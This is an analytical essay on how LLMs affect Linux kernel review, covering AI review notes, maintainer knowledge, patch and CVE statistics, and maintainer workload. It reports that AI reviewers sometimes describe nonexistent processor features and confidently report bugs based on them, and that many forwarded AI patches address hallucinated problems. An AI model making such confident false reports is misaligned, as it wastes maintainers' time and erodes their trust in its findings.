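The rule will also keep out some correct fixes, because a real security hole may open only when a device malfunctions in a way the sender may be unable to trigger. Someone could also try to get around the rule by asking an LLM to write a convincing description of a test that never took place. Kroah-Hartman thinks newcomers' use of LLMs is very obvious, but a maintainer without the device has little besides the description to judge by.

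### Could AI agents run the laboratories?

AI agents can already do part of this work. KernelCI's experimental tool, *mcp*, lets an agent search test results and, if its user has permission, start new tests. Copeland gives the example of applying a patch to the latest mainline and testing it only on two named boards. The agent can then read the logs and compare a failure with known ones. Developers are also discussing a service that would send each failed test to an LLM for a report on the cause.

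Testing on real hardware could help a great deal with the network card. An agent with access to a suitable machine could put it to sleep and wake it a thousand times overnight, which no reviewer would do by hand. Finding the right device may be harder than finding machine time. Kicinski's subsystem merged 1,280 patches for version 7.3, or about 20 a day. If each needed one machine for a night, 20 machines would be enough, and KernelCI's laboratories had over 300 in early 2025. But the 20 patches might concern 20 different devices, most of which no public laboratory owns.

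Agents could write software imitations of the missing devices. Developers commenting on Leemhuis's post debated how well this would work. Supporters pointed out that an imitation can reproduce a rare fault every time and that a suite of them would run in seconds. One developer updates the imitation whenever the real device does something unexpected, so it gradually becomes a record of how the device behaves. Another, who builds simulated hardware for a living, wrote that the simulations expose errors almost every week, either in specifications or in software that had worked only by accident.

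Emulation can therefore find bugs that a physical test misses, and 55% of the bugs that Gong and colleagues studied could appear in an ordinary virtual machine. But somebody has to know about a hardware quirk before they can emulate it. An emulator based on the DisplayPort standard would have accepted both versions of the code that broke people's adapters. An AI could try many invented quirks, but the number of combinations is enormous, and a maintainer would not know which of the resulting failures could happen on a real device.

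Remote boards avoid that problem because they use real chips. The Civil Infrastructure Platform's system, Board At Desk, lets developers connect their own boards to its central test service, and some company laboratories can collect jobs from KernelCI without opening their networks to outsiders. An agent could restart these boards, repeat tests and search for the change that caused a failure, using relays to switch the power or the USB ports. Someone would still have to buy the boards, connect an occasional monitor or printer, and replace broken hardware.

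The 2008 search shows how much of that work is physical. An agent could have chosen which kernel versions to test and read the results. But every test of a faulty kernel could have destroyed a card, and because the damage was intermittent, it took many runs to establish that a kernel was good. The agent would have had to stop after the first card failed unless a person installed a new one.

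## What maintainers know that is not written down

Suppose a network-card driver contains a strange-looking ten-millisecond delay, and only the maintainer knows that one faulty chip needs it. A newcomer may delete the delay. The patch would pass tests on most cards, and a reviewer without the maintainer's experience would probably welcome the faster code.

### Programs as theories

The best-known account of this knowledge is the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur's 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*. Naur argued that programmers mainly produce a theory of the program, which exists in their heads and which source code and documents express only in part. A programmer who has the theory can relate each part of the program to the task it serves, justify the way it works, and see how to fit a new requirement into the existing design. Naur thought this last ability depends on noticing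 how the new requirement resembles something the program already does, and that no list of rules can capture such resemblances.

He described two cases. In the first, a team extended another team's compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The new team had the annotated source, full documentation and the original team's advice, but still proposed several additions that ignored what the existing design could already do. The original team spotted these at once and suggested simpler solutions. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the original team's advice, the old design was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

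The second case, which is closer to critical infrastructure, involves a system of about 200,000 lines that a company sold for monitoring industrial production. The company's engineers had worked with the system for years and diagnosed faults almost entirely from their knowledge of it and the annotated source. Programmers at customer sites had training and full documentation but regularly ran into difficulties that the company's engineers could easily resolve.

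These are anecdotes, and it is hardly surprising that people with less experience did worse. Naur made the much stronger claim that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone. The kernel is some evidence against this, because developers still repair code whose authors left long ago. But they rarely have only documents, since they can also ask people who worked with the authors and search decades of public arguments.

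The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had already stated the wider idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a face among thousands without being able to explain how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. The maintainer could explain the ten-millisecond delay in one line but never has, so it isn't tacit in this sense. An AI reviewer could use that line once somebody wrote it. A maintainer's sense that a patch is heading in the wrong direction may be much harder to put in writing.

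### Review as teaching

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft and classified 570 review comments. Finding defects was the leading reason people gave for reviewing, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect. Twice as many suggested improvements such as clearer code. Programmers also valued reviews because they learned from them and could follow what their colleagues were changing.

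Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues found something similar in *Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google* (2018), which combined interviews and a survey with records of nine million changes. Google introduced review to make people write code that others could understand, and employees still saw education as one of its purposes. People in their first year received more than twice as many comments per change as colleagues who had been there longer. The newer employees may have been learning, or reviewers may have been reluctant to criticise senior people, although Butler and colleagues found no such reluctance in their experiment at Microsoft. Neither the 2013 nor the 2018 study tested what people knew after a review.

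Kernel review can teach people other than the patch's author, because the explanations stay on public mailing lists for years. If an AI reviewer is the first to tell an engineer why a delay in the code has to stay, she corrects the patch, and the maintainer may never have a reason to explain the delay. That does little harm if the AI gives the real reason, but it can do so only if somebody has written it down.

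### How much anyone could write down

In December 2025 Paul McKenney, a senior kernel developer, tried to estimate how much text it would take to explain the kernel. Its memory management code has about 200,000 lines, the same as Naur's industrial system, and Lorenzo Stoakes had written a book of about 1,300 pages on the design of memory management. At that rate, the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, would need a 430-page textbook. McKenney concluded that comments could not make the code understandable to someone who reads parts of it at random.

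Stoakes (2026), in *Follow-up on Linux-kernel code accessibility*, replied that the estimate was far too low. He suspected that his book covered only about 10% of memory management, and he had described only one processor family where the details depended on the processor. A complete account at the same level of detail would therefore take about 13,000 pages, and parts of it would be out of date before anyone finished writing it.

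A reviewer needs only the rules that the patch in front of her might break, and some maintainers wrote such rules down long before LLMs could use them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Review Checklist for RCU Patches* draws on long experience of reviewing patches that use RCU, a method that lets some parts of the kernel read data while others change it. Its first item advises developers to consider another method if the data changes more than about 10% of the time, unless measurements show that RCU is still the right choice. A newcomer could not easily work out that figure from the code.

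Memory locks had no such guide until November 2024, when Stoakes wrote down the rules in *docs/mm: add VMA locks documentation*. He called the locking "complicated and confusing" and had found only comments scattered around the code.

### Notes for AI reviewers

AI reviewers gave developers a new reason to write such guides. Chris Mason, a kernel developer at Meta, started a public collection of notes on each subsystem's rules and assumptions for an AI reviewer to use. According to *Review Prompts for AI-Assisted Code Review*, the collection's own description, the tool loads a subsystem's file only when it needs it. Sashiko relies on these notes and its own sequence of review steps. A new version of the review prompts, which developers discussed in January 2026 in *AI review prompt updates*, also lets the tool search past mailing-list threads. That could recover the reason for a strange delay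 if someone once explained it in an e-mail.

The rules that Stoakes wrote down show what such a note can contain. The kernel divides a program's memory into areas and keeps a record of each one. According to *Process Addresses*, in the Linux kernel documentation, many parts of the kernel have to read these records at the same time, which takes a complicated set of locks. One lock covers all of a program's memory. Since 2023 each area has also had its own lock, so the kernel can bring in missing data for one area without waiting for the program-wide lock.

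Code that changes an area's record must therefore take the large lock for writing and then the area's own lock. The kernel releases the area's lock when the code releases the large one, so the code never releases the area's lock separately.

A reviewer who understands locks in general but does not know this rule can make two opposite mistakes. She may report a bug that does not exist when she sees code that takes an area's lock and never releases it. She may also approve code that takes only the large lock before it changes a record, because using a lock that covers everything looks cautious. Another processor may still be reading the same record under the area's lock alone. An LLM that sees only the patch can make the same mistakes, and two or three sentences of review context could prevent both.

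Short notes may work better than long ones. Roman Gushchin, who develops Sashiko at Google, said in March that a small list of concepts that are hard to grasp from the code can help a lot in finding bugs and avoiding false positives, but that lengthy documentation might be counterproductive.

Other developers soon noticed that people could use the notes too. Ted Ts'o observed in December 2025 that some of the notes recorded invariants, conditions the code relies on, that the kernel's documentation did not cover. Mason had written them for Anthropic's Claude, but Ts'o and others had used them successfully with Google's Gemini, so they are probably more than tricks for prompting one model. Sean Christopherson, who maintains part of KVM, the kernel's support for virtual machines, wanted the facts in the ordinary documentation. He would have liked a detailed account of KVM's "gnarlier internals"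 regardless of AI, and hoped that AI review might supply the staff and motivation to write one, since the needs of human newcomers had not.

The collection has an important weakness as a test of Naur. In April 2026 Mason told Stoakes, who had not realised it, that the subsystem guides were "mostly AI generated". An LLM can usefully work out a rule from the source code or find it in an old e-mail, but that rule was already in writing somewhere. The notes that people contributed from their own experience are better evidence. By January the maintainers of the scheduler and of NFS, a network filesystem, had contributed theirs, and people had reviewed the notes on bpf and on storage devices before Mason included them.

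### When the notes are wrong

Fuad Tabba, an engineer at Google, wrote the guides to KVM and to 64-bit Arm processors in Mason's collection. In *Citation Needed*, a proposal for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, Tabba (2026) reports that the guides catch real bugs in live reviews. But one claim in them was wrong from the start, and another became wrong when the code changed.

The second kind of failure can happen quickly. Less than two hours after Stoakes asked for comments on his locking guide in 2024, Suren Baghdasaryan replied that he was already changing the lock it described and promised to look at the guide over the weekend. Stoakes had asked the right person, but an author who does not know whom to ask may hear of such a change much later.

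Tabba writes that the model guesses when the notes lack detail. He quotes a complaint by Marc Zyngier, who maintains KVM for Arm, about agents that get "creative about specifications". Such an agent describes a processor feature that does not exist and confidently reports a bug based on it. The report is close enough to the truth that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it.

Tabba argues that a finding like this does more harm than a missed bug, and that enough of them will lead people to ignore the tool. Whether it does more harm depends on the bug. Losing an hour of Zyngier's time matters little compared with a fault that stops a power station's control computer, though he might have used that hour to find such a fault. Maintainers also differ in how much these findings bother them. Christopherson, who looks after KVM on Intel and AMD processors, found that Sashiko's useful reports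 outweighed its mistakes "by quite a bit".

Wrong notes could do more damage than missing ones, because the same error would recur in every review and people who read the notes would learn it. Stoakes warned in January that a collection of invariants with subtle mistakes would be worse than no documentation. Stoakes suggested that a maintainer with the right expertise add a Reviewed-by line to such notes, and Mason agreed.

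Tabba would go further and treat the notes like code. Each subsystem's notes would have an owner, listed in the kernel's maintainers file separately from the code's maintainer. The owner would cite the specification or source code for each claim. Each rule would also come with a real past patch for which the right verdict is already known. Anyone who changed the notes could then rerun the AI reviewer on that patch to check whether it still reached that verdict.

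Testing a rule against a past patch can expose a rule that was always wrong, but it may not expose one that has gone out of date, because the old verdict on the old code is still correct. A citation is more useful for catching outdated rules, since a simple program could alert the rule's owner whenever someone changes the cited lines. Neither check helps if the owner has lost interest and ignores the alert.

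Ts'o has suggested keeping the notes in the kernel's source tree, so that each version would have matching notes. That would matter for the Civil Infrastructure Platform's old kernels, because a rule for memory locks in the newest kernel may be wrong for them. But he also saw a copyright problem, because the legal status of LLM-generated text is unclear and a model may reproduce passages from a published book about Linux. He thought it safer to have an LLM list the gaps in the documentation and a person write the missing text.

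Tabba reports that developers at a summit in May supported moving the notes into the kernel tree, but did not settle what standard the notes must meet or who would be responsible for them. He wanted the October conference to decide, and offered to be the first owner. The programme, *AI-Assisted Open Source Development MC* (2026), placed his talk in a 45-minute block on October 6 with a status report on Sashiko and a contribution from Mason and others. Half an hour of open discussion followed, but the programme records no decision.

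Tabba also points out that nobody has a mechanical check that a model with correct notes will reach the right verdict, and his proposal would not provide one. This problem fits Naur's idea of theory, which he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle argued that knowing how to do something cannot consist only of knowing rules, because a person also has to apply each rule sensibly. If that took a further rule, she would need another rule to apply that one, and so on without end.

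Tabba's experience suggests that people can write down more of what maintainers know than Naur's bleakest passages imply. It is weaker evidence of whether an AI reviewer can judge if a change belongs in the design, the ability Naur cared about most. Several developers at the May summit thought that AI reviewers were good at finding bugs but less good at deciding whether to make a change at all. A fairer test would be to run the same AI reviewer, with and without the notes, on the past patches that Tabba wants to collect. Those patches would need to include some that maintainers rejected for their design rather than for a bug.

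### Replacing Andrew Morton

Written notes matter more when the person who knows the subsystem is about to leave. On April 21, 2026, Andrew Morton announced that he would begin stepping away from memory management, which he had maintained since before anyone saw it as a separate subsystem. He received almost no replies. LWN reported from the May summit that he suspected this was because he was asking others to do more work.

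David Hildenbrand agreed to run the tree that combines all memory-management work and takes whatever fits nowhere else, but said he would not do all the work himself. He said a working group would consider how the developers should organise themselves, and that more parts of the subsystem might get their own trees.

The subsystem will be difficult to divide because the same features recur across the 164 source files in its main directory. These include large blocks of memory, limits on groups of programs, and support for machines where each processor is closer to some memory than to the rest. Morton expected that moving code would help only a little. If five people each take one part, a shared tree will show when their patches conflict, and tests will show when the combined code fails. But changes that are each sensible may together gradually spoil the overall design, as the later programmers'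 changes did to Naur's compiler.

Some of Morton's work is not recorded in any file. Dan Williams told the summit that developers had long depended on Morton to press people who were not responding, and Hildenbrand and others will now have to do that. It takes some knowledge of people to tell whether a silent reviewer is busy, has lost interest, or disagrees with the patch but would rather not say so.

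The official list of maintainers can be a poor guide to who does the work. In March, Stoakes proposed removing two of the three maintainers listed for one method of choosing which memory to free, "to reflect the reality on the ground". That left only Morton, a month before his announcement. The practical effect was small because the same files also appear under other entries and the patch added reviewers. But the two names had apparently stayed on the list after it was out of date, and the same could happen with the review-note owners Tabba wants to list there.

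Memory management is still in a much better position than xz was when Lasse Collin needed help. Morton announced his plans early, and his main successor is a well-known developer whom colleagues could question in person. Hildenbrand warned that the developers would not let Morton go easily and would have many questions for him. That fits Naur's view that newcomers can acquire a program's theory only by working closely with people who already have it.

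The knowledge can still diminish if other experienced people do less. Stoakes, who wrote both the book and the locking guide, has already cut back his reviewing.

### What beginners would do instead

Morton told the summit that a few people do most of the reviewing in memory management. They will need successors, and Hildenbrand worried that AI reviewers would discourage beginners. A beginner may spend an evening reviewing a patch, then see that Sashiko has already reported most of the problems. Hildenbrand wanted to keep automated reviews off the public lists and use them as one of the last lines of defence.

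That order matches Tufano and colleagues' advice to read the code before consulting the AI, and both use up experienced reviewers' time. A subsystem's maintainers could withhold AI comments for a few days on simpler patches only, so that beginners have problems to find.

The loss may be smaller than Hildenbrand fears, because few beginners take up reviewing. Matthew Wilcox said he always advises newcomers to start by reviewing, and that they often ignore him. This reluctance predates AI reviewers, though they could make it worse.

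Morton pointed out that new reviewers often ask about hard-to-understand code that experienced developers skip over. An expert who already knows why the driver waits ten milliseconds may not see that the line needs a comment. An LLM may not ask about the line either if it can come up with its own plausible explanation.

McKenney suggested that LLMs could help people understand the kernel's code, which might make up for some of the lost practice. Stoakes disagreed. He thinks AI is useful to an expert who can tell when it is right, which a beginner can't yet do, and that someone who relies on it from the start may never learn to. He offered no evidence for this, and a beginner can check many of an LLM's explanations by running the code. Explanations of why a design is the way it is are harder to check.

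Writing review notes might be a good replacement for some of the work beginners lose. Julia Lawall, another kernel developer, observed that the invariants exist in the developer's head and, for a limited time, in the head of anyone who has tried to reconstruct them. A newcomer who has just spent a week working out a locking rule still remembers what confused her. She could write the note, find a past patch that broke the rule, and send both to the maintainer for review. The maintainer would have to correct her mistakes, probably in public, and that would restore some of the teaching that automatic review leaves out.

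## What the patch record and maintainers report

The kernel has so far been gaining beginners, though Hildenbrand fears that AI reviewers will discourage them. Corbet found that 489 of the 2,362 people who contributed to version 7.0 in April 2026 were first-time contributors, up 47% from the 333 Corbet had counted for 6.19 two months earlier. The 6.19 figure was not unusually low, since LWN counted 262 newcomers in 6.15 and Corbet (2025) counted 310 in *Some 6.16 development statistics*. The number kept growing in 7.1, according to Bootlin.

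Corbet thought many of the newcomers might be using LLMs to find bugs and write patches they would have struggled to write alone, but he called this guesswork. One of his readers suggested that LLMs had also helped people start working on the kernel by explaining its code to them.

The totals suggest that the growth in 2026 came mainly from additional people. The table combines Corbet's counts with BayLibre's for 7.2 and Vaughan-Nichols's for 7.3.

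| Version | Changes | Developers | Changes per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.16 | 14,639 | 2,057 | 7.1 |
| 6.19 | 14,344 | 2,141 | 6.7 |
| 7.0 | 14,251 | 2,362 | 6.0 |
| 7.2 | 16,418 | 2,652 | 6.2 |
| 7.3 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 6.2 |

Between 7.0 and 7.3, changes rose by 32% and developers by 28%. If AI had mainly helped established developers write faster, the average number of changes per developer should have risen more. But newcomers with a single patch lower that average and may hide faster work by others. The table also counts only accepted changes, and reviewers' time limits how many can be accepted.

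The first data from networking did not clearly show a wave of newcomers. In March 2026 Kicinski suspected that AI tools were helping people fix problems they would previously have ignored. To check, Kicinski divided accepted networking fixes since September 2024 into batches of about 100 and looked up when each author had first contributed to the kernel. Those with less than three months' experience averaged about 12% of authors in the older half of the batches and 14% in the newer half. Individual batches ranged from 4% to 24%, so a difference of two points means little. The test would also have missed experienced developers who had started to use AI.

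Six weeks later, Kicinski (2026), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 7.1*, counted 168 people who had posted to the networking list with less than three months' experience or no accepted patch, up from 109 during the 6.18 cycle. This count includes people whose patches the maintainers rejected, which may be why it rose so much more than the share of newcomers among people whose fixes were accepted.

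### How many patches AI wrote

For a few months, the Assisted-by line gave a direct but poor measure of AI use in the kernel. Corbet found it on only 31 of the 14,251 commits in version 7.0, about 0.2%, and thought many contributors were leaving it out when they should have added it. Of the more than 12,000 commits then waiting in linux-next, 105 had the line. By August, it was on roughly 5% of the commits in 7.2, according to an LWN count that OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported. That is about 820 commits, or 26 times as many as in 7.0.

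Some of this increase probably came from better disclosure, because the rule was new in April and developers needed time to learn about it. Nobody can separate this effect from a real rise in LLM use, since a commit looks the same whether its author concealed an LLM's help or had none. Contributors also had a reason to conceal LLM use. One reply to Corbet predicted that people would be less open about it if the disclosure line made maintainers think worse of their patches.

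Kicinski's estimate that AI drove between a third and a half of his subsystem's patches for 7.3 is much higher than 5%. Missing disclosure may explain much of the difference, but "AI-driven" also includes patches that people write by hand after an LLM points out the bug. Someone may also add an Assisted-by line to a patch that an LLM only helped with. The tagged commits are therefore a reasonable minimum for AI use, but some of them are not AI-written.

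Even this measure may soon be lost. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reported the October decision to drop the requirement to declare AI-generated code. Linux 7.3 is therefore the last version that developers prepared almost entirely under that requirement.

### Larger release candidates

Torvalds's weekly test versions, called release candidates, have also grown. The second candidate is normally small because the merge window has closed and few people have had time to report bugs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the second candidate for 7.3 had 615 commits from 292 people. Torvalds wrote that the size might be random but everyone would blame AI, because "it's an easy thing to blame". Constantin pointed out that anyone could check how many commits had an Assisted-by line, but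 nobody had published the number.

Torvalds had been making similar remarks since the spring. Neowin's *Linus Torvalds expresses concerns over unusually large Linux 7.0 RC6 patch count* reported that he was nervous about the number of late patches two weeks before the release of 7.0. In LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026), he suspected the same pattern was continuing, "probably due to AI tooling". TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reported that by August he was calling the sixth release candidate for 7.2 the biggest rc6 in years by number of commits, and describing the seventh as part of a "new normal".

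Late fixes matter more for safety than a large merge window does, because people have less time to test them before the release. A release candidate can also be large for reasons unrelated to LLMs. The first candidate for 7.4 was the largest ever, but much of its apparent size came from Coccinelle, an older tool that applies the same edit wherever code matches a pattern. Reviewers can check such edits mostly by reading the pattern. The second candidate was large partly because Torvalds had been too busy to include everything in the first, according to Slashdot.

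Fikar noted in a Czech report, *Linus Torvalds již vidí světlo na konci tunelu*, that most of the fixes in that second candidate changed only one or two lines. Short fixes can be among the hardest to check, even though their line counts make them look trivial.

### Why vulnerability records are rising

A CVE is a numbered public record of a security flaw. Through much of the 6.x series, each kernel release fixed about 500 such flaws. The number passed 1,000 with 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2, according to a Kroah-Hartman slide described in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. On that trend, 7.3 could pass 2,000. If each record corresponds to one commit, the share of commits that fix a recorded vulnerability rose from about 3.5% to 9%.

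People with AI tools are now searching code that hardly anyone had read for years, and Tom's Hardware attributes the rise in recorded flaws mainly to this searching. A flaw gets a record when somebody notices it, so the rise doesn't mean that the kernel became three times as dangerous. Intel's security team later confirmed some of the findings as real vulnerabilities, and many others are minor flaws in obscure drivers.

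The people who assign the records have also changed their methods. The kernel project began numbering its own vulnerabilities in early 2024. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports that Sasha Levin told a conference the following year that people doing this work by hand fell behind, missed important vulnerabilities and sometimes recorded harmless bugs. The team therefore used LLMs to look for commits that resembled earlier vulnerability fixes. A better search could raise the count even if developers had fixed the same bugs.

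The count also doesn't show whether AI-written patches are introducing vulnerabilities, because a flaw that developers fixed in 7.2 may have been in the kernel since 2010. To find out, someone would have to use each repair's Fixes tag to find the faulty commit, then count the flaws by the year they entered the kernel. The total for 2026 would be too low at first, because people have had little time to find that year's mistakes. Even the short-lived graphics bugs in Pebblebed's analysis lasted 1.4 years on average, and developers began sending AI-written patches in large numbers less than 1.4 years ago.

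Each record still makes work for people who maintain old kernels, such as the Civil Infrastructure Platform's small team, whether or not the flaw is new.

### Levin's hash table

Counts do not measure how well people reviewed a particular patch. The best-known early example of an LLM-written patch is the change to the kernel's tracing code that Levin discussed at the 2025 conference. The LLM wrote all of it, including the commit message. Levin reviewed and tested it, and it went into version 6.15 under his name.

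The patch replaced a custom hash table with the kernel's standard version. A hash table sorts entries into numbered buckets so that the kernel can find one quickly. The old code specified the number of buckets, 128, while the standard version needs the exponent, 7, since 128 is 2^7. The LLM made this conversion correctly. It also removed a later step that had kept the bucket numbers within range and was no longer necessary. Levin presented the patch as an example of the small, well-defined tasks that LLMs did well.

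But the patch also dropped a marking from the table's old declaration, and reviewers didn't notice. The marking identified the table as data that is read often but rarely changed, which the kernel keeps together, away from data that changes often. When one processor changes a piece of data, other processors have to discard their fast local copies of everything stored next to it. Without the marking, the table still gives correct answers, but lookups may be slightly slower.

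A functional test would pass, and few users would notice the delay. The missing word was also easy to overlook because reviewers were comparing an unfamiliar declaration with a cleaner standard one. A person making the same replacement by hand could have lost it too, so the case is weak evidence that LLMs make unusual mistakes. It does show that an expert can review and test an LLM's work and still miss a small loss.

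A senior maintainer later said that he would have looked harder at the patch if he had known where it came from. Readers of Corbet's article had already argued about disclosure. One was baffled that Levin had apparently seen no need to disclose the LLM's part. Another replied that nobody discloses which editor they use and that only the correctness of the patch matters. A third answered that reviewers have learned to look for the mistakes well-meaning people make, and that LLMs make different ones, such as writing plausible code around a function that does not exist.

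That example is less worrying than it sounds, because a patch that calls a missing function will not compile. The lost marking is harder to catch. Disclosing the AI's involvement could have helped if it had led somebody to compare the old and new declarations word by word, but it would not have told them where to look. In the experiments on labelled code, most reviewers who learned of AI involvement did not change their ratings or decisions. One maintainer sincerely believes he would have been more careful had he known, but he formed that belief after hearing about the mistake.

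### AI-assisted patches from respected developers

By mid-2026, established developers were also using LLMs for large changes. LWN's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* describes two such changes that reached the memory-management developers at about the same time. Both came from well-respected people but were received very differently, so neither reputation nor the use of AI can explain the difference. This is mildly encouraging for the chain of trust, because a contributor's good reputation evidently did not guarantee a large AI-assisted series a good reception.

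Torvalds posted his first AI-assisted kernel patch in October. It made a synthetic test, which measures a single operation, run 23 times faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*. Reviewers then found a race condition in the patch series, a bug that appears only when events happen with certain timing. Torvalds handed the work to another developer.

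Here review caught a race in code from the most senior person in the project. A speed test is a poor way to find a race, since code that skips necessary waiting will often run faster until the timing goes wrong. Someone had to think about what else might be running at the same time. Conditions for the reviewer were also close to ideal, because everybody knew that AI had helped, the author was willing to listen, and a patch by Torvalds attracts far more readers than an unknown contributor's fix to an old driver.

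The patches that most need tracking are those nobody has written articles about, such as a newcomer's fix that one tired maintainer applied in July. If that fix contains a race condition, the first sign may be a rare crash in 2028.

### What maintainers say about the load

The networking figures for the 7.1 cycle give some support to complaints about overload. Kicinski compared them with 6.18, another large cycle. The core maintainers committed 1.6% more changes, but the list carried 21% more messages, at 318 a day, so each accepted change took almost a fifth more messages. Developers posted about 150 patches per working day, and the average number of revisions rose by 10%.

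Over the same cycle, the share of changes with a reviewer from a company other than the author's fell to 42.9%, the lowest Kicinski had recorded. It had been 53% in the year to March 2026, according to netdev. Reviewers from other companies are the most independent readers a patch gets, and someone trying to sabotage the kernel from inside a company would have to get past them. The figures come from e-mails, so they leave out people who read a patch without replying, but there is no obvious reason for such reading to have increased enough to make up for the loss.

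Kicinski blamed the ease with which newcomers could now produce plausible but incorrect code and the extra work that AI reviewers created. He estimated that maintainers were spending around half their time trying to disprove AI reviews. He was especially frustrated by supposed fixes to 20-year-old code that no current maintainer cared about or felt responsible for. Some contributors sent semi-automated fixes from a shared e-mail address, so his contributor count may be slightly too low, and a maintainer cannot tell from the address who will answer questions about a patch.

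He had already changed how he chose what to review. His software ranked submissions partly by how much the sender's company reviewed other people's work relative to how much it posted. Submissions from a company that reviewed too little could wait up to two days longer. This gives employers a reason to supply reviewers, but a newcomer without an employer can hardly benefit from colleagues' reviews.

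Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains the kernel's bpf code for sandboxed programs, was more critical before the summer holidays. Starovoitov (2026), in *[ANN] Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs* described people who took a bug report from an AI, let the AI write a patch and sent it without much thought. "3 out of 4 such patches are wrong," he wrote, without explaining how he had counted.

His figure covers only patches that he thought people had forwarded carelessly, so it may not hold for AI-written patches in general. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Kroah-Hartman's estimate of at least a third, which covered security findings from the best tools. To get two good patches, a maintainer has to check three if a third are wrong, but eight if three-quarters are wrong.

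Starovoitov told senders to ask a second LLM whether the bug needed fixing. He said he would ignore any fix that came without a reproducer, a program that triggers the bug, because its absence suggested that the AI had hallucinated the problem. He also rejected reports of race conditions that appeared only after someone added an artificial delay to the kernel. He wrote that such bugs were about as likely as a hardware crash caused by cosmic rays.

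Asking for a reproducer should get rid of many imaginary bugs, much like Kroah-Hartman's hardware test. The rule about delays is riskier. Adding a delay makes a rare overlap happen reliably in a test, but the same bug may still occur without the delay. An attacker can also try the same operation millions of times or slow down the right part of the machine, so a bug that is rare in ordinary use may still be dangerous. The rule makes more sense for bugs with no security consequences.

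He required anyone who had sent more than about ten patches to review other people's patches too. Anyone who just forwarded AI output without reviewing could expect bpf's maintainers to ignore them.

### Stoakes withdraws

In November, Lorenzo Stoakes gave up reviewing outside his own areas of memory management, saying that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* also quotes his estimate of how much of the work he saw was AI-generated: "Nowadays it's pretty much half of what I see, if not more."

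If half of the submissions are AI-generated and people still send as much work of their own as before, the total has doubled. That would overload any team that was already spending most of its available time on review, as in the simple queue described earlier. But some developers have probably switched to LLMs for patches they would otherwise have written by hand, in which case the total has grown by less. Stoakes also had to judge the origin of many patches by their style. His estimate is close to the top of Kicinski's range for networking, which makes it more believable, although both men were exasperated when they gave their figures.

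Kicinski and Stoakes were both already familiar with the problem, and neither opposed every use of AI. Kicinski thanked the people who built the review tools and said that AI caught many valid issues. Stoakes had objected in the spring when Morton proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments, according to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*. Their accounts are valuable because they see hundreds of patches that never enter the kernel and so don't appear in its release statistics.

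These are only a few people's accounts. Maintainers who feel overwhelmed have more reason to write about it than those who are coping, and no one has asked a random sample of kernel maintainers the same questions. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, but they asked what evidence people want before approving a change. They did not measure how much AI-written work reaches kernel maintainers or how many maintainers are thinking of giving up.

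Whether or not Stoakes's estimate is right, he has stopped reviewing patches outside his areas. The remaining developers have to review those patches themselves or let more of them through with one fewer experienced reviewer.

### Is bpf catching up?

Torvalds had been more hopeful three days before the report of Stoakes's withdrawal. When he announced the second release candidate for Linux 7.4, he relayed Starovoitov's remark that bpf fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) quotes Torvalds as adding that most other areas had probably not reached that point, but that the tide might be starting to turn.

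The remark deserves attention because Starovoitov had complained sharply in July and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits of AI. It also fits the idea that the flood will ease as developers work through the old bugs, at least the ones a given tool can find.

But the comparison does not show that the backlog is shrinking. Suppose bpf receives 50 bug reports and 60 fixes in a week. If 20 of the fixes repair bugs that their senders found with an AI and never reported separately, only 40 address reported bugs, and the list of open reports grows by ten. These figures are invented, but Starovoitov did describe people sending a bug report and patch together in the summer.

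His policy could also have reduced the number of reports, because people who know that he will dismiss an improbable race may stop reporting such races. That would save maintainers' time without fixing any code. Starovoitov would need to publish how many reports bpf received, how many led to an accepted fix and how many he closed as "Won't Fix".

Torvalds wrote that AI had driven much of the recent work and that he would probably stop mentioning it, since people could take it for granted. Some press reports went further. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* describes bpf as having more AI-written fixes than bug reports, but Linuxiac notes that Torvalds did not identify which patches came from AI.

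If bug reports for bpf have started to fall, that may be partly because its maintainers refused so much. Networking has more old drivers and more people posting to its list, and a driver fix often needs hardware that the maintainer does not own. Newer AI tools may also find bugs that the current ones miss, which would make reports rise again. Developers could run the same model on the same part of bpf every few months. If it found fewer real bugs each time, they would know that fewer bugs remained and that they were not merely discouraging people from reporting them.

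### How AI agents fare on GitHub

Much larger collections of AI-written changes exist outside the kernel. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* introduced AIDev, a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests by five AI agents in 61,000 GitHub projects. Projects accepted the agents' pull requests less often than people's, but often dealt with them faster. The agents' changes also tended to be structurally simpler. With an agent, one developer submitted as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years.

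A smaller study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) by Miku Watanabe and colleagues, examined 567 pull requests that people had made with Anthropic's Claude Code across 157 open-source projects. The projects accepted 84% of them, compared with 91% of similar human-written ones. Of the accepted AI-assisted requests, 55% needed no further changes.

That looks far better than Starovoitov's one in four, but the two figures describe different situations. Developers who use Claude Code on a project they know can discard its bad attempts before anyone else sees them, while Starovoitov was describing strangers who hadn't done so. Many GitHub projects also have only one or two active developers, so the person who asks an agent for a change may be the one who accepts it, whereas a kernel contributor almost always has to convince someone else.

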